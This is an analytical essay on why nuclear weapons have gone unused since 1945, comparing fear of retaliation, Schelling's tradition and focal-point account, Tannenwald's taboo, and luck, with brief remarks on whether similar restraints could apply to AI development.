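# Why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945: deterrence, tradition and taboo, and what each implies for limits on AI development

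## Eight decades without nuclear use, and what has to be explained

No one has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945, when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days after bombing Hiroshima. Nine states now have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Wittner (2026), in *The Rulers of the Nuclear Powers Are Slow Learners*, puts their combined stock at about 12,100 warheads. Several of these states have fought long wars, and lost some of them, without using a nuclear weapon. In November 2026, amid public speculation about an American nuclear strike on Iran, Cook (2026) wrote in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like* that such a strike would be the first since 1945.

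Governments have tested nuclear weapons, stationed them abroad and threatened enemies with them, but none of this counts as use under this narrow definition. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald defines use similarly in *The Nuclear Taboo*, as any dropping or launching of a nuclear weapon except in a test. In a broader sense, states have used the weapons all along. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) said that since 1945 they had served effectively for influence, though never on a battlefield or against a population. An explanation of non-use has to account for why governments that paid for these weapons, wrote war plans around them and relied on them in diplomacy never used one in war.

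In the first decades after 1945, few people expected nuclear weapons to go unused. Tannenwald notes that once a weapon has proved useful in one war, armies rarely fail to use it in the next. By the 1980s the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons, and military organisations were trained to deliver them. In 1953 President Eisenhower approved a policy document that described nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Schelling thinks the sentence was more rhetoric than fact, but it was the official position.

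The best-known forecast came from the British novelist C. P. Snow. Schelling recalls that Snow said on the front page of the *New York Times* in 1960 that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals, and that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. But in the passage Tannenwald quotes from Snow's address of 28 December 1960, Snow said that within ten years at most some of the bombs would be "going off", and called that "the certainty". This is weaker than a prediction of war, because a bomb can go off by accident. Even so, no nuclear bomb went off in war in those ten years.

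Others made predictions like Snow's, and Mueller (2018) collects several in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the world would reach extinction, barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century. The strategist Herman Kahn saw very little chance that humanity could get through several decades of unchecked arms racing. As late as 1979 Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist scholar of international politics, thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards strategic nuclear war. Mueller concludes that either humanity has been extraordinarily lucky or the forecasters overstated the risk. The risk may also have been real but held down by something, and most of the scholarship on non-use tries to explain what that was.

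### Two puzzles

It helps to split the record in two, because the obvious explanation covers only part of it.

Between states that both have nuclear weapons, the obvious explanation is fear of retaliation. Schelling thought this was enough for the United States and the Soviet Union, because the prospect of a nuclear reply made starting a nuclear war look unwise except in the worst military emergency, which never came. But the two superpowers did not fight each other with conventional weapons either, so perhaps what needs explaining is why there was no war at all. Mueller argues that the Soviet leadership did not want a third ruinous world war and never seriously considered attacking Western Europe, which would mean that nuclear deterrence had little to prevent. Tannenwald points out that it would be easier to credit fear of retaliation if the major powers had fought conventional wars with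 each other without using nuclear weapons.

India and Pakistan have since come closer to that condition. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) describes their 2025 clash as the first large-scale aerial combat with missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states. Neither side used a nuclear weapon. This is consistent with both fear of retaliation and a shared aversion to nuclear use, so it does not favor either explanation.

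The second puzzle is non-use against opponents that had no nuclear weapons with which to reply. The main cases are these:

- the United States in Korea (1950–53), Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991
- Israel against Egypt and Syria in 1973
- the Soviet Union in Afghanistan (1979–89)
- Britain against Argentina in the Falklands in 1982

Tannenwald adds the later American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the first years after 1945, when the United States had a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming lead.

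The most recent case is the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026. Pickaxe Mountain, a site linked to Iran's nuclear programme, may lie up to 100 metres under granite, and Cook reports that even the largest American conventional bombs would struggle to destroy it. President Trump nonetheless said in October that he would not use a nuclear weapon in the war, according to Reuters' *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026).

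The behaviour of the weaker side is also puzzling. China attacked American forces in Korea when it had no bomb of its own, and Argentina seized British territory in 1982. These attacks are hard to understand if nuclear weapons frighten everyone. Tannenwald suggests that states without the weapons had come to expect that nobody would use them. She also observes that most such states do not live in daily fear of nuclear attack, though they have no defence against one. Sweden and Switzerland, she notes, once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons but dropped the idea without an American guarantee of protection.

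The record may be less puzzling than it looks, because nuclear weapons may not have been much use. Mueller says that conventional weapons can attack all but a few targets just as effectively, and if he is right, a government could have refrained from using nuclear weapons without fear or moral scruple. This probably explains some of the record, especially in guerrilla wars, where there were often few targets. It is a weaker explanation for 1991, when Iraqi troops were in the open desert and Tannenwald judges that a small nuclear weapon would have been militarily useful and killed few civilians. Conventional bombs may also be unable to reach a deeply buried site like Pickaxe Mountain. The phrase "could not retaliate" is also open to doubt, since China and North Korea had no bomb in 1950 but their Soviet ally did. Such allies explain part of the second puzzle but not all of it, since Argentina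 in 1982 and Iraq in 1991 had no nuclear protector likely to risk its own cities for them.

### Two logics of restraint

Scholars usually sort the explanations by the kind of reasoning they attribute to leaders. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) sets out the standard division. Under a logic of consequences, people choose by comparing the likely results of their options. Under a logic of appropriateness, they follow the rule for how someone in their position should act in that kind of situation. If generals propose a small nuclear strike on an isolated armoured column, a president who reasons by consequences asks what the strike would gain, who might hit back and what other governments would do next year. A president who reasons by appropriateness may reject the strike without considering those questions, out of a belief that the head of a civilised state does not do such things.

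Rationalist accounts explain non-use by the costs and benefits a state expects from using the weapon. The most familiar risk is retaliation by the victim, and another is retaliation by the victim's ally. But a government may also hold back for fear of wider consequences, such as setting a precedent that other nuclear states could follow in later crises. The literature calls this self-deterrence, and it can operate even against an opponent that cannot retaliate. One version, the tradition account, treats non-use as a practice that reinforces itself. Each year without nuclear use strengthens the expectation of another, and a state that broke the practice would lose standing and face a world where others felt freer to do the same. Much of this reasoning comes from Schelling, who argued that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons holds largely because everyone recognises it.

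Normative accounts explain non-use by shared beliefs about what is right or fitting for a state to do. Tannenwald defines a norm as a shared expectation about behaviour, or a standard of right and wrong. A taboo is an especially forceful prohibition surrounding something that a society regards as dangerous. She defines the nuclear taboo as a powerful de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. It grew out of revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some leaders came to find nuclear use unthinkable, while others did not feel the taboo themselves but expected their publics to condemn them if they used the weapons. Tannenwald argues that no adequate explanation of non-use can leave the taboo out, but she does not claim that it explains all or even most of non-use, and she grants that it is not yet a fully robust prohibition.

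Non-use is a behaviour, while "tradition" and "taboo", as this literature tends to contrast them, are competing explanations for why it continues. A long run of non-use therefore cannot by itself be evidence for either. Tannenwald says explicitly that the taboo is the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Other writers use the terms more loosely. Schelling moves between "taboo", "convention" and "tradition" within a few pages, and John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, was already complaining of a "taboo" in 1953 while trying to get rid of it. A politician or scholar who uses the word may mean a moral prohibition or just a strong habit that would be damaging to break, so it is worth checking which.

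Both accounts can be partly true. They might apply to different cases. This is roughly Schelling's position, in which the threat of retaliation explains why the superpowers did not use nuclear weapons against each other, and an inherited inhibition explains most other cases. Or the two might be hard to separate within a single decision. Goddard and Larkin cite Tannenwald's reading of the Korean War, in which worry about the public reaction at home and abroad held Eisenhower back. Tannenwald takes this as a normative restraint, but a rationalist can treat the same worry as a calculation about political damage. I doubt they disagree deeply about Eisenhower himself, who on this reading was calculating, but he had political damage to consider only because other people found nuclear use morally repugnant.

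### Luck

The remaining possible explanation is luck. Tannenwald accepts that it played some part, and Schelling wondered whether to call the record an achievement or "stunning good fortune".

If the chance of nuclear use is the same every year, *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 81 years since 1945, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent gives a 92 per cent chance of no use. At 1 per cent the chance is 44 per cent, at 2 per cent it is 19 per cent, and at 5 per cent it is under 2 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against anything like Snow's forecast. If the chance of nuclear use were nine in ten per decade, the chance of six decades without it would be one in a million. The record is only weak evidence against a yearly risk of 1 or 2 per cent, which would still make nuclear use more likely than not over the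 next 81 years. Even at one in a thousand a year, a figure Bunn uses to illustrate how small risks add up, the chance of at least one use over a thousand years is about 63 per cent.

The real risk has surely not been constant, but higher during crises. Bunn cites President Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was one in three. He also cites a 2022 estimate by American agencies that Russia was 50 per cent likely to use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Neither figure is strong evidence, since the first is one man's guess and the second depends on a condition. But if Kennedy was anywhere near right, the risk in 1962 was higher than anyone would choose to accept.

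Fear, habit and moral aversion affect how large the risk of nuclear use is in a given year, while luck concerns whether the remaining risk came to pass. Strong restraints and a little luck could have produced the same 81 years as weak restraints and a lot of luck. Researchers can't tell which happened from the record of non-use alone, so they also study what leaders said in private and how people choose in wargames and surveys.

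### Why the choice of explanation matters

The explanations differ on how restraint would end. If fear of retaliation has prevented nuclear use, the danger comes when a leader believes that the other side cannot or will not strike back. A tradition is vulnerable to anything that blurs the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, or that leads governments to doubt one another's restraint. A taboo can weaken as memories of Hiroshima fade, or as people learn to see some new weapon as an exception. These differences already produce conflicting forecasts. Goddard and Larkin show that small, accurate nuclear weapons look either harmless to non-use or a serious threat to it, depending on which mechanism one thinks has prevented nuclear use.

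The three explanations also differ on who is restrained. Fear of retaliation protects states that have nuclear weapons, or an ally with them, but does not protect the rest. The tradition account extends further, but mainly to governments that expect to survive long enough to benefit from other states' restraint. A regime facing collapse within days has little reason to care about precedent. The taboo restrains people who have absorbed it or who answer to others who have. Schelling worried in 2005 that new nuclear states might not inherit the inhibition. He took some comfort from the Soviet Union, since few Western observers in the 1950s would have predicted that it would lose a war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons.

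The explanations also differ on whether anyone could build the same restraint around another technology, such as advanced AI. Copying deterrence would require rivals who can hurt one another badly and who know whom to blame. A tradition needs a line that all sides can see and a way to notice when one of them crosses it. The nuclear taboo began with the destruction of two cities, and a comparable revulsion may not be able to form without a comparable disaster. If the world has mostly been lucky, there may be much less to copy than eight decades without nuclear use would suggest.

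## Fear of retaliation

The most familiar explanation for non-use is that a state that used a nuclear weapon would expect to be hit by one in return. Each state builds nuclear forces that a surprise attack could not completely destroy. Its rival expects the surviving weapons to hit its own cities, so it does not attack. Neither side has to trust the other, and no outside authority has to enforce restraint.

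The American strategist Bernard Brodie set out this argument in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design, had called it a weapon for aggressors because it favoured surprise. Brodie's *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) replied that this assumed an attacker with no retaliation to fear. An attacker that did face retaliation would gain little by destroying the enemy's cities a few hours or days before losing its own. Even the winner would suffer more physical destruction than any defeated country in history. Brodie concluded that armed forces, which had so far existed to win wars, would now exist chiefly to avert them.

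Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, separates deterrence from defence. A defence makes an attack hard to carry out, while a pure deterrent leaves the country open to attack and relies on the threat of a punishment greater than any gain. This threat works only if the weapons would survive an attack. If each side could wipe out the other's weapons in one blow, both would have a reason to strike first, if only for fear that the other would. Deterrence is therefore stable when both sides' cities are exposed but their weapons are safe. Strategists call this mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

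President Kennedy made survivable weapons part of official American policy. His 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quotes, called for enough forces to survive a first strike, get through the enemy's defences and "inflict unacceptable loss". The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence had stringent requirements, especially for forces based close to the enemy, and that states would have to keep working to meet them. Many people had assumed that any two nuclear-armed states would deter each other automatically.

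### How likely does retaliation have to be?

Suppose a leader is considering a nuclear strike. Let *G* be what the strike would gain compared with not using the weapon, *C* the cost of nuclear retaliation, and *p* the probability that the leader assigns to it. The leader holds back when

*p* × *C* > *G*

If a leader values the gain from an attack at 1 and the loss of the country's main cities at 1,000, any chance of retaliation above one in a thousand is enough to deter the attack. At a 5 per cent chance, the expected loss is fifty times the gain. Brodie likewise argued that retaliation does not have to be certain, as long as the attacker believes there is a good chance of it.

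The inequality also shows where deterrence is weak. *G* depends on what happens if the leader does nothing, so it can be very large for a leader who is losing a war and expects to lose power as a result. *C* counts only the extra damage that using nuclear weapons would bring, so it shrinks for a leader who believes that a nuclear attack is already on its way. Bunn lists both situations among the incentives to use nuclear weapons first. He also describes cases in which *p* would look small: the victim has neither a bomb nor a nuclear ally, a first strike could destroy most of the victim's forces, or the attacker thinks a limited strike would go unanswered.

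### The theory of the nuclear revolution

Late in the Cold War, Waltz, Robert Jervis and other political scientists extended this reasoning into a general account of world politics, now called the theory of the nuclear revolution. As Avey (2023) reconstructs it in *Just Like Yesterday?*, the central claim is that once two states have survivable nuclear forces, neither can win a war against the other, and neither is likely to escape this condition later. Nuclear war between them should be very unlikely, and so should major conventional war, because the losing side could still devastate the winner. Such states should also have little reason to race for more weapons or to compete for allies and territory.

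Waltz compared two crises to illustrate how fear of retaliation affects leaders. In 1853 and 1854 Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia and blundered into the Crimean War on scant information. In the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev were extremely cautious. "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" Waltz asked. He did not think the size of the arsenal mattered much. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of his later work, quotes him as writing that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one".

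Jervis also argued that people usually fight harder to keep what they have than to take something new. In a conventional war, a stronger army can make up for weaker resolve, but it cannot when neither side can protect itself from nuclear retaliation. Jervis therefore thought, in a passage Avey quotes, that nuclear weapons magnified an advantage defenders of the status quo had always had.

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, went furthest. Goddard and Larkin credit him with the idea of an "existential" deterrent, which works simply because the weapons exist. He set the threshold for unacceptable damage very low, writing in 1969 that a decision that brought even one bomb down on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder". According to Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein (1995), he stressed how unsure leaders are about how deterrence works and how much they fear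 escalation in a crisis. Brodie had been less confident. He rejected the idea that the bomb's mere existence made war impossible, because the horrors of modern war should already have deterred the governments of the 1930s and had not.

### Cost and credibility

A threat can deter because the punishment would be terrible, or because the other side is sure it would come. Goddard and Larkin call these mechanisms cost and credibility, and criticize recent research on non-use for treating them as one. Waltz and Bundy based their arguments on cost. Herman Kahn and the strategist Colin Gray worried about credibility, and argued that the United States needed defences for its enemies to believe its threats.

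The disagreement shaped American policy. The Eisenhower administration threatened "massive retaliation", an instant major attack by means and at places of its own choosing. Critics accepted that such an attack would be devastating, but said that in a real crisis the policy would leave the president to choose between surrender and suicide. American planners then developed smaller options, so that a president could respond to a limited attack without destroying both the United States and the Soviet Union.

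Robert Powell, a political scientist who built mathematical models of nuclear crises, explains in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) that a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the war would destroy the state that started it. Schelling's answer was that a state can take steps in a crisis that raise the chance of events slipping out of control, without threatening to start a nuclear war deliberately. The other side must then decide whether the dispute is worth the danger. Schelling called these "threats that leave something to chance".

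Powell then asks how much risk a state would accept. Let *w* be the value of prevailing in the crisis, *s* the cost of backing down and *d* the cost of disaster. A state that runs a risk *r* of disaster in order to prevail can expect *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*, while a state that backs down gets −*s*. Setting the two equal gives the largest risk worth running, which Powell calls the state's resolve:

*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*)

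If *w* and *s* are both 1 and *d* is 99, *R* is 2 per cent. If *d* rises to 999, *R* falls to 0.2 per cent. A threat of worse damage can therefore be much less believable and still deter. If the threatened damage is smaller, the threat must be more believable, which is one reason small, accurate nuclear weapons worry some scholars. When backing down brings no loss and disaster is far worse than victory is good, *R* is close to *w*/*d*, which matches the break-even probability *G*/*C* in the simpler inequality.

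Powell argues that crises happen because neither side knows who is more resolute. If both knew, the less resolute state would give way at the start. Because they don't, each may push on, hoping the other will quit first, as in an auction where the bids are amounts of shared risk. In one of Powell's examples, a state that would accept a 10 per cent risk in exchange for certain victory ends up running a risk of about 1.5 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, but ten such crises would together carry a 14 per cent chance of disaster. Repeated crises could therefore eventually lead to nuclear war, even if leaders are fully rational and almost every crisis ends without one.

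### Fear of escalation

A leader might hope to avoid all this by using one small weapon, perhaps on an isolated airfield. The danger is then that the fighting grows into a full nuclear exchange. With the gain and loss from the first example, a one-in-fifty chance of that would still make the expected loss twenty times the gain. Kennedy thought the chance was far higher. According to Goddard and Larkin, he said at a December 1962 meeting on NATO policy that there was "no way to prevent escalation" once someone had decided to use nuclear weapons. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, writes that many scientists, policy experts and political leaders of the 1950s and 1960s also feared that nobody could control a nuclear war.

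Leaders had good reason to fear retaliation. In 1974 the Nixon administration ordered its planners to prepare limited nuclear options that would spare Soviet command centres and major cities, in the hope that Moscow would show similar restraint. According to Scott Sagan in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, General Lee Butler and the Pentagon official Franklin Miller discovered in the 1980s that the military's target planners had quietly adopted their own definition of a "city". A strike ordered to spare cities would have obliterated them anyway, and a Soviet leader could hardly have recognised it as limited.

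But the danger of escalation restrains only leaders who believe in it. The officials who wrote the 1974 directive thought they could keep a nuclear war limited, and did not know what the planners had done. Bunn notes that a leader facing a devastating defeat might likewise believe that a limited strike would prevent it and frighten the enemy out of retaliating.

Leaders can also use the fear of escalation to coerce an opponent. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* opens by quoting Schelling's 1966 statement that one possible purpose of a limited war is to raise the risk of a larger one. Avey finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that mutual vulnerability makes war less likely, because if both states raise the risk, the larger war may well happen. Fear kept leading officials from deliberately starting a nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, but the historian Marc Trachtenberg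 concluded from the records that they accepted some risk of one and manipulated that risk to put pressure on Moscow.

### Why did the superpowers keep competing?

The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons for decades after each had enough to destroy the other, which is hard to explain if mutual vulnerability made competition pointless. Defenders of the theory have often blamed foolish or ill-informed leaders. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press reject this excuse in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* and argue that competition was a sound response to an insecure world. In Avey's summary, they think states struggle to reach and preserve a nuclear stalemate, and find deterrence difficult even while it lasts. A rival can always invest in counterforce, the ability to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it launches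 them.

Counterforce has to work extremely well to make a first strike safe. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, and the attempts were independent, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, and by Bundy's standard even one surviving weapon is too many. The attempts might not be independent, though. An attacker that hit the command system, or found a new way to locate submarines, could disable many weapons at once.

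Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* uses declassified records from 1969 to 1979 to show how American leaders saw the problem. According to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, Green found that these leaders never fully accepted that a permanent stalemate existed. They bought weapons to destroy Soviet missiles, planned for a long nuclear war and used arms control talks to protect American advantages. They worried that small technical changes could alter the outcome of a war, and they doubted that Moscow believed in the stalemate either. Soviet leaders probably expected civil defence to preserve a political and economic cadre, according to a 1975 intelligence estimate. Sagan accepts much of this but thinks Green overstates civilian leaders' control of policy, as the secret definition of a city suggests.

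The defenders' best reply is that the critics accept the prediction that matters most here. Avey points out that they concede that both nuclear war and major conventional war between nuclear-armed states are unlikely. Parts of the critics' work also support the idea that fear of inadvertent escalation keeps states from fighting. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (2021) defends the theory as an explanation of how nuclear states behave, and argues that beliefs and symbols matter more when officials only imagine wars instead of fighting them. On that view, some of the arms race may have been a contest over appearances.

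The critics weaken the theory's claims about competition more than its explanation of non-use. A government that buys more missiles because it fears losing its existing ones in an attack still expects its enemy to retaliate. But the critics may be right that retaliation stays likely only because states keep working to maintain their ability to retaliate, which is close to what Wohlstetter argued. China's recent build-up fits this view better than Waltz's claim that a minimal deterrent is enough. Experts had worried that too few of China's missiles would survive an American attack, and in 2022 the Pentagon expected China's stockpile to reach about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

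### Opponents with no bomb

Against a state with no bomb and no nuclear ally, *p* is zero, and fear of nuclear retaliation gives an attacker no reason to forgo even a small gain. Brodie warned in 1946 that a bomb which its owner could use without fear of a similar reply "will clearly encourage aggression". The United States was then in that position. Brodie observed that, to reassure the other powers, it was relying on its reputation for benign intentions and its obvious weariness of war, neither of which is deterrence. The American monopoly is a weak test, however, because the United States fought no major war between 1945 and the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and so had little occasion to use the bomb.

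Vietnam is a better test. In the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, Tannenwald stresses that American officials called the war vital and accepted enormous destruction. Operation Rolling Thunder, a three-year campaign that began in March 1965, dropped more bombs on Vietnam than fell on all of Europe in the Second World War, yet the United States chose to lose the war rather than use a nuclear weapon.

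Rationalists often answer that the target's nuclear patron might retaliate. This is plausible for North Vietnam, which had Soviet and Chinese support, and for Egypt and Syria in 1973, which had Soviet support. Powell's reasoning also supports this answer, because even a small chance of Soviet retaliation could outweigh the gain from a strike.

A Soviet threat to retaliate would have been hard to believe, because Moscow would have had to risk its own cities to avenge Vietnamese ones. Waltz expected a state to show more will in defending its own territory than an attacker would show in taking it, but a patron is defending someone else's. He also agreed with Charles de Gaulle that nuclear weapons make alliances obsolete at the strategic level, although Waltz allowed that the United States might be able to protect Western Europe. A rationalist can still say that a one-in-a-thousand chance of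 retaliation would have been enough to deter an attack. But then the patron explanation fits restraint towards almost any country with a nuclear-armed friend, so non-use alone cannot show whether the explanation is true. Better evidence would be records of leaders worrying about the patron's response when they rejected nuclear use.

Fear of retaliation, even by a target's nuclear ally, does not explain why Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, or the United States against Iraq in 1991, since neither target was likely to have such an ally's protection. Either Britain and the United States had too little to gain from using the weapons, or doing so would have had harmful consequences for them other than retaliation.

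## The line between nuclear and conventional weapons as a focal point

A government that uses a nuclear weapon might harm itself by destroying a limit that keeps its other wars from growing. Schelling based his account of non-use on this idea. He argued that enemies who cannot negotiate can still keep a war within limits if both can easily recognise them, and that the line between nuclear weapons and all others is unusually easy to recognise.

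A focal point is an outcome that people converge on without having agreed on it, because each expects the others to pick it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) introduced the idea with a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. Each has to guess where the other will go while the other is making the same guess, so they need a place that each is sure is obvious to both.

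Schelling tried puzzles like this on a few dozen people. When they had to meet someone in New York with no place or time arranged, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They lived in New Haven, so people from elsewhere might have chosen another spot. People also find it easier to meet at a place that is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one.

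Focal points can also settle matters when interests conflict. In another puzzle, two commanders each wanted as much territory as possible without a battle. Each had to draw the line his troops would occupy without communicating with the other, and the troops would fight unless the lines matched. Twenty-eight respondents drew their line exactly along the river. Fifteen others ignored the river and drew fourteen different lines, so 55 of the 56 possible pairings among them ended in a clash. The river might give one side the worse half of the map, but that side still did better than it would have by fighting.

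### Finding limits in a war

Schelling thought that enemies in a limited war face much the same problem. Both may want to stop the war from spreading, but talks are difficult, and a government that asks for limits may look weak. Each side therefore has to propose limits through what it does and doesn't do. In Korea, the United States did not bomb air bases in China. Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture that Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to American targets, to preserve the rule that the raids started in Korea.

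Limits of this kind have to be simple. Neither side used poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, and Schelling argued that "no gas" worked because any weaker rule would have raised questions about how much gas, where and against whom. His 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length, applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. A rule that allowed ten weapons but not eleven, or strikes on airfields but not bridges, might be sensible, but it would not be obvious enough for both sides to guess it.

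Suppose two enemies would each tolerate small nuclear weapons. One takes "small" to mean less than one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the other less than five. The second fires a three-kiloton shell and believes it has kept to the limit. The first sees a violation and replies with something bigger. If the rule is "no nuclear weapons", they cannot misunderstand each other in this way, because both will see any nuclear explosion as a breach.

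Schelling proposed a test in which people would each write down a limit on nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they liked, and win a prize only if they all wrote the same one. He predicted that anyone who chose something other than a simple, all-or-nothing limit would match few others, if any. He reported no results and granted that the test could not prove which limits would survive in a war. He also thought that the growing variety of nuclear weapons made partial limits harder to find, because once weapons came in every size, no particular size was a natural limit.

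Critics doubt that enemies understand each other's actions so well. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), an American politics blog, objected to Schelling's belief that force can carry a clear message. As the blog interprets him, North Vietnam should have understood the destruction of a quarter of Hanoi as proof that the United States could destroy the rest but would rather not. The objection is strong against finely measured bombing but weaker against the argument about the nuclear line. Destroying a quarter of a city is a matter of degree, and Schelling's own theory implies that enemies will have trouble agreeing on what a given degree of destruction means.

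### Different by convention

In his Nobel lecture, Schelling distinguished two meanings of "conventional". It can mean ordinary, or it can mean treated as settled, as if by agreement. He said nuclear weapons are different by convention in the second sense. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could make nuclear weapons with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs, so size no longer separated the two kinds. Schelling asked what could be so terrible about a nuclear depth charge used against a submarine far from land, or a nuclear mine that blocked a mountain pass.

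He had heard two answers. One was that the difference was an axiom, as in "If you have to ask that question you wouldn't understand the answer." The other was that any use of nuclear weapons would cross a clear line and could lead to further use. Some people compared a small nuclear weapon to "one little drink" for a recovering alcoholic. Some thought the weapons would get bigger because there was no obvious size at which to stop. Others thought commanders would be impossible to restrain once they had permission to use any nuclear weapon.

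No war has tested whether limited nuclear use would escalate, but the belief that it would may be enough to make leaders hold back. In *Arms and Influence* Schelling argued that if everybody expects things to become more dangerous after the first nuclear explosion, even a leader who finds the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons silly will hesitate to authorise one. He also saw that if someone does use a nuclear weapon, both sides will expect rapid escalation, and that expectation could help bring it about.

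The convention also grew stronger over time. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and that no country had used the bomb on another in "19 peril-filled years". Using it now would be "a political decision of the highest order". He was speaking two months before an election, so the speech is limited evidence of how he would have decided in a war. Schelling, struck by the nineteen years, took Johnson to imply that the nuclear states had built up an investment in non-use, which any use would put at risk.

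The nineteen years without nuclear use had built up an expectation that the next war would be non-nuclear too, and a government could end that expectation by using the weapon once. Preserving it was a reason to keep abstaining, even if an economist might object that the years themselves were a sunk cost. Schelling admitted that nobody knows whether the expectation would recover.

This reasoning cannot explain the earliest cases. In 1950 American and South Korean troops were trapped around the port of Pusan, and the British prime minister flew to Washington to urge President Truman not to use the bomb. Schelling did not recall American officials or the public worrying much about losing the chance to build a tradition of non-use. Something else must have prevented the use of nuclear weapons until there was a tradition to protect.

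### Paying to keep the line clear

If governments value the line, they should be willing to give something up for it. Schelling's largest example was the build-up of conventional forces in Europe. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, began pressing NATO to build expensive conventional forces so that it could rely less on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but it spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs. Schelling said this ability would have been useless in a war that was bound to go nuclear. He concluded that the two sides had in effect made an arms control agreement, even though one of them denied it. He ranked it above every other East–West arms understanding of the Cold War, except possibly the treaty limiting missile defences.

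The Soviet purchases have other possible explanations. Cummings, in *'People, ideas, machines' II*, writes that scholars who interviewed Soviet officials and read documents after 1991 found plans for early and heavy nuclear use, including at the outbreak of a conventional war in Europe. Cummings is a political strategist rather than a historian of the period, but this is a serious objection to Schelling's argument. Soviet commanders might have wanted conventional bombs to destroy NATO's nuclear weapons before either side used any. The spending suggests they thought a war could begin without nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show that they shared an interest with NATO in keeping it that way.

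The neutron bomb is a more direct test, because a government had to decide whether to build a weapon that might blur the line. It was a small hydrogen warhead that released more of its energy as radiation and less as blast and heat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017) explains that it was meant to stop Soviet tank armies, since the radiation could penetrate armour that protected crews from blast. NATO's older battlefield warheads would have devastated the territory they were supposed to defend, so the threat to use them had become hard to believe. A less destructive weapon would make the threat more credible, but it might also make leaders more willing to carry it out. Opponents quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Weapon ‘threat to S.A.L.T.'* argued in 1977 that the weapon's precision might tempt commanders to use it.

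According to Schelling, people had worked out the main argument against the weapon some fifteen years earlier. The argument was that leaders would be tempted to use such a mild weapon where they would not use other nuclear weapons, and that this would wear away the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. He thought the argument was valid, whether or not it deserved to be decisive.

The neutron bomb got further than Schelling suggested when he said that the public reaction left it "on the drawing board". The United States tested one in 1962 and briefly deployed a neutron warhead on an anti-missile system in 1975. Carter (1978) only deferred production in his *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, and said that Soviet restraint would influence the final decision. He also ordered new missile and howitzer warheads that could take the neutron components later. In 1981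 President Reagan decided to produce neutron weapons but store them in the United States rather than send them to Europe.

Carter's deferral embarrassed the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who had privately won his cabinet's support for deployment, and Senator Sam Nunn said that it would hurt NATO. But it is hard to say how much the firebreak influenced Carter's decision. He had wanted European governments to commit to hosting the weapon before he ordered it, while they wanted him to decide first. Viola, in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, uses declassified documents to argue that Carter thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages. A Harvard Kennedy School case study mentions reports that he was reluctant to embrace a bomb known for killing people and sparing buildings, a concern distinct from escalation.

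Nuclear explosions for civil engineering could also blur the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. From 1961 to 1973 the American Project Plowshare set off 35 nuclear explosives in 27 tests, in the hope of using them to dig canals and harbours and release natural gas. Schelling said that the decisive argument against such projects was that they would get the world used to nuclear explosions. In 1960 he had suggested that a government wishing to weaken the distinction could use "nuclear dynamite" to move earth in poor countries.

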